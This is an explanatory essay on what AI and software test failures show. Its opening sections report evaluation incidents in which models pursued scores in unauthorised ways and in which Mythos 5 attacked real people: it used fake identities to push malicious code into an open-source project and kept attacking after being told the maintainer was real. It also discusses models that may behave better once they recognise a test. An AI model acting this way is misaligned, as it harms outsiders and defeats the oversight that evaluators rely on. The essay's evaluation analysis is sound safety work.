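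The models were at fault for pursuing the score in a way nobody had authorised, and the test environment was at fault because it failed to contain them. OpenAI pointed out that it had given the models broader capabilities than usual to measure their hacking skills. The incident is hard to score because an agent that obtained the answers would not have earned its points, yet breaking into a company's systems takes the kind of skill the test was meant to measure.

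### The institute's 122 runs

Later that month AISI had an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a challenge in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, against people and organisations unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

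AISI's account of the causes includes several faults in its own set-up:

- It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.
- No monitoring system was watching the runs as they happened.
- The instructions did not forbid the agents to use the internet against outsiders.
- In some runs, a configuration error made the task seem impossible within the rules.

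XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 7 of 10 runs with faulty instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route. But AISI notes that agents also did this in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The other models provide a rough comparison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the remaining five models' 44 combined. At Mythos 5's rate, those five models would be expected to have about nine such runs. The permissive set-up was therefore not enough to produce the behaviour, unless the faulty instructions happened to go mostly to Mythos 5. The model was not enough by itself either, since it could not have reached anyone without internet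 access.

TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı* quotes Anthropic as saying that the test did not reflect its standard models and that the normal safeguards were off, and OpenAI as saying that the conditions did not represent everyday use. In October, however, Anthropic said that the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to cyber incidents and reflected wider problems with the model's conduct in tests, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

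Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed they were simulated, more of the blame would fall on a confusing test. Järviniemi and colleagues checked this by replaying the incident in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the malicious code. They made up to 16 edits to the summary of the model's earlier work, adding information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when allowed to continue the task, it carried on with the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

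A sincere mistake about the maintainer therefore explains the behaviour poorly, because correcting it changed the model's answers but not its actions. The researchers describe the behaviour as a form of "motivated reasoning". When the model argued about whether the maintainer was real, its clearly invalid arguments all favoured the conclusion that would let it continue. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too. These replays were themselves simulations, and the researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decisions.

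### Why newer models behaved better

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main explanation in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
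| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's perfect record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might have attacked if attacking had been easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because its output described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs, so it may have treated the targets as imaginary. Even so, its attacks were outside the task it had been given.

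Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better. Anthropic's own replays also showed a large gap between models, with Mythos 5 beginning the attack in 83% of them and three other models in 0 to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause of the improvement, with Anthropic suggesting that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI's researchers write that they "cannot confidently attribute" the improvement to alignment, because the newer Anthropic models also suspected they were in an alignment test much more often. These positions are compatible, since training may have contributed even though the tests may be unable to show how much.

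A simple model shows why the attack rate alone can't decide the matter. Let $q$ be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, $r_1$ its attack rate in those runs and $r_0$ its rate in the others. The tester observes

$$r=q\,r_1+(1-q)\,r_0$$

but wants to know $r_0$, since in real use there is normally no test to recognise. Suppose an old model never recognises the test and attacks in 60% of runs, while its successor attacks in only 6%. If the successor recognises the test in 90% of runs and never attacks in those, it must attack in 60% of the rest, exactly like the old model. If it attacks in 6% of runs whether or not it recognises the test, the improvement is real. The observed total is the same in both cases.

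By this reasoning, recognising the tests could explain all of the improvement in Opus 5.5, which never attacked, only if the model recognised practically every scenario as a test. That is a demanding condition, but we can't rule it out, because models may recognise a test without writing that they have.

A further reason for caution is that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in the 100 scenarios but frequently did in AISI's replays of the July incident, even in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Because the replays drew on records of a real event, they may have looked less like an alignment test. But they also started with the attack nearly under way, and a model may be more likely to continue a plan than to begin one. Here too, the difference may not be due to the models recognizing a test.

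Testers could start by comparing runs where a model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't. This is weak evidence, because a model may begin to suspect a test when it sees an opportunity to attack. A better experiment would change how often the model recognises the test, by presenting the same scenario with more or fewer signs of a test, or by suppressing the internal activity that accompanies recognition. If a newer model's attacks increased as recognition fell, recognition had been reducing them. If attacks stayed rare, training would be the better explanation. Anthropic could also compare versions of one model from before and after a change in its alignment training, using scenarios that both versions recognise equally often. AISI can't do this alone, because it lacks detailed information about the training.

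For now, bad behaviour in these tests should count for more than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating an attack as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 also mentioned one when reasoning about a real person. In June, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

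More realistic tests would help, but the open internet access that helped make AISI's July test realistic also gave the agents a way to reach real people. AISI has since tightened its control of internet access and added live monitoring, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. It used simulations for its follow-up experiments, but GPT-6 Astra recognized them as simulations so often that the researchers left it out of the replay results.

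## What a failed test refutes

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that no number of observations can prove a universal theory, but a single contrary observation can refute it. Dijkstra's remark about the presence and absence of bugs makes the same point about programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, a test resembles an experiment that tries to falsify the hypothesis that a program is correct with respect to its specification. For the fare program, the inference goes:

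1. If the program is correct, it returns the required fare for every age.
2. The required fare at age 12 is 10 euros, and the program returned 5.
3. Therefore the program is not correct.

A physicist whose prediction fails revises the theory, whereas a programmer whose program fails a test keeps the rule about children under 12 and changes the program until the hypothesis of correctness is true. Raymond Turner's explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that a specification is a requirement, not a description. Developers of a trained model can often withdraw part of their claim instead, for instance by no longer recommending the X-ray classifier for films from portable machines.

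### What the tester has assumed

The second premise above takes a good deal for granted. The tester has only seen a test report a failure. To conclude from this that the program is wrong, the tester also has to assume that:

- the oracle is right, so the specification really does require 10 euros at age 12;
- the input is in the domain, so the company does sell tickets to twelve-year-olds;
- the harness worked, so the program received the number 12 and the test recorded what it returned;
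- the requirement is the intended one, so the company did not mean "up to 12" when it wrote "under 12".

If $C$ is the claim that the program is correct and $A_1$ to $A_4$ are these assumptions, what the tester really knows is

$$(C\wedge A_1\wedge A_2\wedge A_3\wedge A_4)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{the test passes}$$

A failure then refutes only the conjunction. At least one of the five statements is false, but the failure does not show which.

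The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906. A physicist needs many hypotheses to derive a prediction and to read the instruments, so an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer where an illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker has an easier job, because he can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. A programmer can also examine each part of the fare program, but finding a fault in the X-ray classifier is more like diagnosing a patient.

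The statistical claim is that the classifier misreads no more than 5% of the second hospital's films. The 220 disagreements in 1,000 films refute it only if the assumptions hold, and each assumption can be checked.

| Assumption | How it could be false | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle is right | The radiologists misread some films | An outside panel reads the 220 disputed films |
| The inputs are in the domain | Some films show hands | Someone sorts the films |
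| The harness worked | The hospital's software shrinks the films | An engineer compares the pixels before and after |
| The requirement is the intended one | The developers did not count mild cases as pneumonia | Both sides compare their written criteria |

Duhem's point allows some of the five possible explanations to be more likely than others. Chance could account for up to about 64 errors. To save the claim by blaming only the radiologists, one would have to suppose that they misread at least 156 of the 1,000 films. If the panel sides with the classifier on 30 films, 190 errors remain and the claim is still doubtful. But several smaller problems can add up. Together, 60 misreadings, 50 shrunken films and 50 hands would be enough to save the claim, so finding one assumption mostly sound does not settle the matter.

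The panel is also an oracle and can be wrong. Popper held that even reports of observations are provisional. Groce, in an essay on Popper's book, extends this to software, where testers can distrust the tests and the specification as well as the program. Checking has to stop somewhere, and for Popper it stopped at statements the investigators agreed to accept for the time being.

### Justifying the result of a test

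If a test is an experiment, its result must itself be justified. Angius (2014), in *The problem of justification of empirical hypotheses in software testing*, interprets three practices of software engineers as ways to justify test results. These practices correspond to strategies that experimenters use to separate valid results from invalid ones.

One check is redundant computation. If the same calculation gives a different result on a second machine, the first failure may have come from the machine. The second hospital could rerun the 220 films from the original files on other hardware.

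Another is *fault seeding*, which works like checking a thermometer in boiling water. Before testing, engineers plant $S$ faults in the program. If the tests find $s$ of these and $n$ others, they estimate the number of original faults as

$$N=\frac{nS}{s}$$

Suppose testers plant 20 faults, and the tests find 15 of them along with 30 original faults. If planted faults are as easy to find as original ones, the tests found about three quarters of each, so the estimate is 40 original faults, 10 of them still hidden. The hospital could do the same by slipping in 50 films whose diagnosis a later CT scan confirmed and counting how many the radiologists read correctly.

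The third practice, formal methods, uses mathematics to prove that a program has a property. If a test then seems to show that the program lacks it, the tester has reason to suspect the test or the hardware. Formal methods help little with the classifier, because nobody has a formal definition of a film that shows pneumonia.

Angius also regards coverage criteria as *theory-laden*, meaning the choice of inputs already depends on ideas about the program. In a later review, *On the Experimental Foundation of Computing* (2022), he describes how testers deduce a program's behaviour from a model of it and then look for that behaviour when the program runs.

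Much testing is less orderly than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Viola Schiaffonati's view that most experiments by software engineers are explorative, because engineers try a system out without a theory that predicts the result. The second hospital's check was explorative. The radiologists ran 1,000 films through the classifier to see how it would do, and the check could not distinguish between possible causes of the failure. A controlled experiment would vary one suspected cause and hold the rest constant, for instance by filming the same patients on the same day with a portable and a fixed machine.

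### Severe tests

A system can also pass a test when the claim being tested is false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo therefore asks for *severity*, meaning that a passed test supports a claim only if the system would probably have failed were the claim false. Mayo (2026), in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition*, gives a weak version of this requirement. Data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was practically incapable of finding flaws in the claim.

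Severity depends on the claim as well as the test. The classifier misread 500 of 10,000 held-out films, and this was a severe test of the claim that it misreads fewer than 6% of the first hospital's films. If that claim were false, we would expect at least 600 errors, and the chance of seeing 500 or fewer would be about 1 in 100,000.

The same result hardly tests the claim that the classifier recognises pneumonia from the lungs. If the classifier instead relied on a marking that matches the diagnosis on 95% of the first hospital's films, it would still score about 95%, whether it was tested on 10,000 of those films or a million.

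To test the second claim severely, the developers need films that show either the marking or the disease, but not both. They could collect 20 films with pneumonia but no marking and 20 clear films with the marking, and require 30 correct answers out of 40. A classifier that follows the marking would get all 40 wrong, and one that guesses at random would pass about once in 1,000 attempts. A pass would therefore be good evidence that the classifier uses something other than the marking, though it might still be using another shortcut, such as the patient's posture.

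A failed test is weak evidence against a system if a faultless system would probably have failed it too. For example, some SWE-bench tasks had tests that required a function name the task description did not give.

### Do image networks see as people do?

Networks that label photographs have become about as accurate as people, and their internal activity helps to predict activity in the brain's visual system. Many researchers have concluded that the networks recognise objects in much the same way as people. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* that such evidence does not meet even the weak severity requirement. A network with millions of parameters can solve a task in many ways, so one that relies on quite different cues from people could still match their accuracy and help to predict their brain activity.

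Mayo describes an experiment that does put the claim at risk. People and networks learn to classify objects from labelled examples. An object's class depends on how its parts are arranged, such as which part is above the other, but nobody tells the learners this. When a new object has its parts in the familiar arrangement, people and networks both put it in the expected class. The experimenters then swap the positions of the parts. People typically assign the rearranged object to a different class, but the networks don't. People had learned the arrangement, whereas the networks had apparently learned the parts, which were enough to classify the training examples correctly.

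The networks would have agreed with people on the familiar arrangement whether or not they were similar, so that agreement was weak evidence of similarity. Mayo calls the second result falsifying rather than merely negative, assuming the experiment had no hidden flaw. That assumption raises Duhem's problem again. A defender of the networks could say that people had years of experience with arranged objects, and that a network with similar experience might have learned the same rule. The claim could then still be true of some possible network, but not of the ones in the experiment.

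In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue more broadly that current networks account for almost no findings in the psychology of vision. In a 2022 talk, *Researchers Comparing DNNs to Brains Need to Adopt Standard Methods of Science*, Bowers contrasts scores for predicting brain activity with ordinary experiments, which vary one factor to test a hypothesis about causes.

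The replies mostly concern what to do next. Spratling (2023), in *Comprehensive assessment methods are key to progress in deep learning*, agrees that both the networks and the methods of assessing them are deficient but proposes a different remedy. Other commentators accept that predictive power is not sufficient but consider it necessary and a good place to start. Still others want training and test tasks closer to the problems that biological vision has to solve. These replies do little to weaken the argument about severity, because many wrong models may also meet a necessary condition.

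In a comment on Mayo's essay, Bowers describes a newer case, Centaur, a model of human behaviour that appeared in *Nature*. Centaur predicted people's responses better than established cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. Bowers and colleagues then changed the materials. In a memory test, Centaur could often recall 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. In a test of reaction time, it could give accurate responses in 1 millisecond. By Bowers's account, *Nature* declined to publish the criticism on the grounds that Centaur is not a theory and nobody should expect it to replicate people in extreme situations.

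Whether the digit test refutes anything depends on the claim. If the claim is only that Centaur predicts responses in experiments like the original 160, a test with 256 digits may fall outside its scope. The journal's answer protects only this narrow claim. If the claim is that Centaur models human memory, the result counts heavily against it, since limited short-term memory is a basic fact about people.

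### Can software malfunction?

Suppose the checks at the second hospital confirm that the classifier misreads the films. It seems natural to say that the classifier malfunctions. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, deny that software can malfunction in the way a single physical object can. They distinguish two kinds of malfunction:

- An object *dysfunctions* if it performs its function less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth will sometimes fail to start the engine, unlike other motors of the same model. A cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction if every gun of that model misses as often.
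- An object *misfunctions* if it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect. Some film cameras took perfectly good pictures but overheated and could burn the user.

Their argument about dysfunction has four steps.

1. An object dysfunctions only if it does worse than one can expect of its type.
2. All copies of a program contain the same instructions.
3. So, as long as the hardware works, no copy does worse than any other.
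4. Therefore a copy cannot dysfunction, and any error that the copies share belongs to the design.

Suppose a programmer wants to multiply two numbers but types `x + y` instead of `x * y`. Given 3 and 4, every copy of the program returns 7 instead of 12, even though it follows its code exactly. Floridi and colleagues conclude that only the designer can be responsible for the error.

They make a similar argument about side effects. In 2008, an update to the online game EVE Online used a file with the same name as one that Windows needs to start, and several thousand computers would no longer start. Every copy of the update had this fault, so there was no normal copy to compare a bad one with. They accept that a whole product can misfunction in a loose sense if a comparable product does the same job without the side effect, but they trace this to the design as well. In practice, an owner can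 have one faulty camera repaired, but a manufacturer has to recall a badly designed model.

Dewhurst's *Mechanistic miscomputation* takes the related position that a programmer's error cannot make a computing mechanism miscompute if the mechanism is physically working correctly. In 1950, Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which the machine does not carry out its instructions, from errors of conclusion, in which it carries them out and still gets the wrong result. On Dewhurst's view, only errors of functioning would be miscomputations.

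The output 7 is still a failure, because the requirement was to multiply. The dispute is about where the fault lies. For the multiplication program, Floridi and colleagues have a convincing answer, since one can open the code and point to the plus sign.

### A design that nobody wrote

Part of the argument applies to the X-ray classifier. The two hospitals' copies have the same parameters, so they produce the same output for a given film, apart from rounding differences that depend on the hardware. The 220 errors do not show that the second hospital received a defective copy.

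The faulty design is harder to identify, because training set the parameters and nobody decided that the classifier should respond to a marking in the corner. *Miscomputation in software* (2017) discusses this difficulty using an error by Google Translate. If training data are just an input, the system followed the specification of its learning algorithm and there was no programming error. If the data are a separate part of the system, they need their own specification, which unsuitable data may violate. The second view is more useful to the X-ray developers, because a data specification could have required films from several hospitals and a check that no marking correlates with the disease.

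Manganini (2025), in *Bias and Miscomputation*, divides a learned system into the training sample, the program that does the training, and the learned model. The learned model has no functional specification of its own, because its function emerges from training. Manganini then distinguishes three kinds of error:

- *Errors of design* occur in the sample or the training program, such as incomplete data or a loss function that does not suit the network's last layer.
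- *Errors of prediction* are wrong answers by the learned model, and some of them are unavoidable because even the best possible classifier would make them.
- *Errors of justification* are answers with a bad basis, even when they are right. In one well-known case, a classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

Errors of justification include the shortcuts described earlier, which held-out tests seldom reveal. Tracing an error back to the training program is also difficult. *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software* (Nakajima, 2019) proposes that faults in the training program distort the trained model in ways a tester could measure, and illustrates this with models trained on handwritten digits.

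Chance in training is a problem for the claim that software cannot dysfunction. Suppose the developers train ten versions with different seeds, and nine each misread about 60 of the second hospital's 1,000 films while the tenth misreads 220. If the training procedure defines the type, the tenth version dysfunctions by Floridi and colleagues' definition, because it is less reliable than one can justifiably expect of that type. The developers could even discard it and use another version, much as one would replace a bad starter motor.

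Floridi and colleagues could answer that each set of parameters is its own type, with its own identical copies. They allow the comparison to depend on the level at which one describes the system. But developers deciding whether to retrain or collect different films need to compare versions, and at that level a trained model can be a faulty instance of a good design.

Manganini also questions whether the designer's intentions should be the only standard. She argues that correctness depends on how the requirements of a system's various users converge in a particular context. This view would cover the case of the two hospitals applying different standards to mild pneumonia. But it makes blame harder to assign, because a hospital that installed the classifier without stating its own criterion would share responsibility with the developers.

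### Wrong answers that carry information

Adversarial examples raise a different question, whether the classifier has made a perceptual mistake. Ilyas and colleagues found that some of the patterns behind these examples do predict the correct labels of ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that such a pattern may be an *artifact*, a third possibility besides random noise and a real feature of the object. An artifact is something that the processing adds, and it can still be useful for prediction.

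A lens flare in a photograph is an artifact in this sense. It helps to locate the sun, but its shape depends on the lens as much as on the light. Buckner's mathematical example is the *Gibbs phenomenon*. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up sine waves. For a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, the sum is

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x+\frac{\sin 3x}{3}+\frac{\sin 5x}{5}+\dots\right)$$

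With any finite number of waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. More waves push the peak closer to the jump, but its height settles at about 1.18 instead of 1. The peak can therefore be used to locate the jump very accurately, but not to measure the signal there.

People's inability to see a pattern doesn't make it an artifact, however. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people, and those contrasts may explain why a mating display works. Buckner suggests three ways to tell artifacts from real features:

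- Researchers can classify the patterns and trace each kind to its cause. Engineers did this for the checkerboard patterns in early computer-generated images, which came from the step size of one operation in the network.
- They can analyse the same data with different methods. A pattern that appears under all of them is less likely to come from any one method.
- They can intervene. If changing what the pattern stands for changes the outcome, as when a pattern in a protein chain lets chemists produce a particular fold, it is probably not a mere artifact.

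The second method works only if the methods differ in the right respect, and Buckner admits that researchers do not yet know which choices produce which patterns. Two networks built in similar ways may share an artifact, just as two cameras with the same lens produce the same flare.

Buckner also points out that usually no fact settles what an artificial image "really" shows. This weakens the assumption that the oracle is right, at least for images that a program generated from scratch. The point has less force for an X-ray with slightly altered pixels, because a CT scan can show whether the patient has pneumonia. If the classifier changes its answer to the wrong one, it has failed at its task. Buckner's argument is about why it failed. Developers who train the classifier to ignore the pattern behind the error may remove an artifact or information about the disease that no radiologist can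 see.

### Faults and insufficiencies in road vehicles

Car makers need to classify failures without first settling these disputes. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, which appeared in 2022, concerns the safety of the intended functionality. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics, such as a short circuit or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although everything works as built. Their cause is a *functional insufficiency*: either the specification left out a situation, or the system does not perform well enough in it. If low sun dazzles a camera and the car does not brake for a pedestrian, an inspection afterwards may find nothing broken. (If a fault is any defect in code, data, training or design, many insufficiencies are faults too. The standards use the word more narrowly.)

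*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) applies similar terms to neural networks in highly automated driving. An insufficiency in the network causes an error only when particular data, the *triggering event*, expose it. Examples of errors are a missed object, a wrong estimate of an object's position and an answer that comes too late. An error may or may not make the whole vehicle fail, for instance by braking unnecessarily. If the network misses a pedestrian in one video frame but detects them in the next, the car may still stop in time. Engineers can therefore improve the network or add safeguards elsewhere that catch its errors.

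ISO 21448 also sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The examples here are invented.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Heavy rain, in which the system hands control to the driver in good time | A rare road sign that the system ignores without consequences |
| Hazardous | Low sun, in which the camera misses pedestrians | A person carrying a large mirror, whom the camera also misses |

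Engineers try to make known hazards safe by improving the system or restricting its use, and they test to discover unknown ones. A failed test can be valuable even if nobody finds a fault, because it reveals a hazardous situation that was previously unknown.

This scheme fits the X-ray classifier better than the argument about malfunction does. The developers' code may have run exactly as written, on hardware without defects. The insufficiency lay in how the model classifies portable films, and conditions at the second hospital triggered it far more often than those at the first. If the checks confirm this, the hospital can send films from portable machines to radiologists only. Under the accuracy figures assumed earlier, the classifier would then misclassify about 15 of the other 727 films, or 2%, without any change to its parameters.

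## Inherent limit or gap in the test

Sending portable films to radiologists protects patients, but the developers still have to decide whether to keep working on those films. They should continue if another training run or a few thousand more examples would fix the errors, and stop if classifiers of this kind cannot read portable films at all. Critics of AI often claim that a whole method has an inherent limit of this sort, and their evidence is usually a failed test.

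### From a failure to a limit

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. The task has a solution, and the scoring is fair.
2. The failure persists when testers change the prompt, the tools, the budget of time or text, and the random seed.
3. It persists in models that different developers trained in different ways.
4. Some property of the method explains the failure.
5. Therefore the method cannot do the task.

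The first premise does not hold if the answer key is wrong or the task leaves out necessary information. The second does not hold if the model succeeds under even one variation, unless that variation does the task for the model (for example, a prompt that contains the answer). The third does not hold if one model of the same kind succeeds. This premise is also weaker than it looks, because developers copy each other's designs and train on much the same text, so ten failing models may be closer to one observation than to ten. The fourth does not hold if another explanation predicts the failures equally well, or if the failures remain after the suspected property is changed.

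Sometimes the fourth premise is enough on its own. Suppose the hospital's software shrinks every film to 224 by 224 pixels, and two films, one with a small patch of pneumonia and one without, become identical. No classifier that receives only the shrunken films can classify both correctly. This is a proof, so nobody needs to try other seeds or other developers' models. But it applies only to classifiers that receive films of that size, and an engineer could remove the limit by changing a setting.

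Without such an explanation, the argument generalises from the prompts and models that people happen to have tried. Its strength then depends heavily on whether "the method" means one model that works without notes and may write 64,000 tokens, all language models, or all neural networks. Evidence that one such model has a limit may be almost no evidence that all neural networks share it.

### Competence, performance and construct validity

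Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, the knowledge or capacity a system has, from *performance*, what it does in particular circumstances. Someone who knows how to multiply may still get a long multiplication wrong in a noisy room. Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. He asks when a strange failure shows that a machine lacks a capacity people have, and when it shows only a superficial obstacle to using that capacity. He recommends comparing people and machines under similar constraints. The second premise of the argument above is that testers have looked for such obstacles and found none that matter.

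The human side of a comparison can also be unfair. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses *anthropofabulation* to mean scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Buckner argues that researchers have examined machine performance very sceptically but have paid little attention to how they choose and score the human equivalent.

A defender of any system could dismiss any failure as a matter of performance, so the defender should have to name the obstacle, remove it and show that the system then succeeds. The case for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 meets this standard, because the model solved nearly all the games once it could keep its reasoning between moves.

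A test has *construct validity*, a term from psychology, if it measures the ability it is said to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a benchmark score by itself describes only how a model did on one dataset under one scoring rule. To conclude anything about an ability such as recognising objects, a researcher needs further assumptions about the task, the scoring and the distribution of the data. In one of their cases, the Fragile Families Challenge, research teams used years of survey data to try to predict how children's lives would turn out, with little success. Such outcomes may be unpredictable, or the survey may not have recorded what matters.

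### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a claim about the limits of *reasoning models*, language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles because they could raise the difficulty in small steps and check every move with a simulator:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves.
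- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides on a single row, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves for $n$ checkers of each colour.
- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although most were well below their length limit. Giving the models the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental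 barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. His most damaging objection, aimed at the first premise, was that the Apple test included River Crossing puzzles with no solution. The puzzle cannot be solved for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet a model that correctly identified such a case as impossible scored zero.

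His other objections concerned the second premise. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, more than the 64,000 the test allowed. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. He also concedes that most models had collapsed before nine disks, long before they could have run out of tokens. Listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550.

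In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks and River Crossing from six pairs up. They write that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs on, which understates the problem, because the puzzle then has no solution. They answered other objections well. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, so the models were not running out of space. The collapse also remained when they set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which rules out random draws as the main cause. Models also mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

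"The Illusion of Thinking" deliberately excluded answers written as programs. The paper argues that a teacher who sets an integral wants to see the student's working and learns nothing from an answer that software produced. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are also very common in training data. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of step-by-step execution, but it limits the conclusion to models without tools, while the paper's talk of fundamental barriers suggested something broader.

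### The repaired puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. They used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, and the model solved even those with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

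The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because a four-seat boat allows a simple pattern. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Repeating this gets everyone across in 197 trips without separating any actor from their agent. Still, the model had to write a very long list of moves without a mistake, so length alone does not cause the collapse. With five pairs and three seats, only a few sequences work, and no simple pattern leads to them.

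Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the problem of output length in the Tower of Hanoi by asking for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. The failure therefore persisted after one change of budget and one change of model, which supports the second and third premises.

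It did not survive a more thorough change of harness. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their software gives a language model the current position and the strategy and asks for a single move. It repeats the question until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and all wrong answers agree (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

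$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

A model that gets each move right with probability $p=0.99$ has a 37% chance of getting through 100 moves without voting. If the model votes on each move and accepts one only when it leads by three votes, the chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves is 34%. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. Small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

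This shows that the models could already make the individual moves. It doesn't refute Shojaee and colleagues' observation about models that write the whole solution in one go, because here a conventional program stores the position, counts the votes and passes on the strategy. Whether the language model "solved" the puzzle depends on how much of the program's work counts as part of the method.

### Results from 2026

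Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle and again found sharp collapses, but where they occurred varied by model. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable on River Crossing, while the other four often failed. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth level of difficulty. If the collapses came from a limit that all language models share, they should not vary so much between models.

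The study counted an answer as a collapse if it was unfinished when the budget ran out, so Lawsen's objection applies again. The program that checks Checker Jumping also accepts a jump over a checker of the player's own colour, though the rules forbid it.

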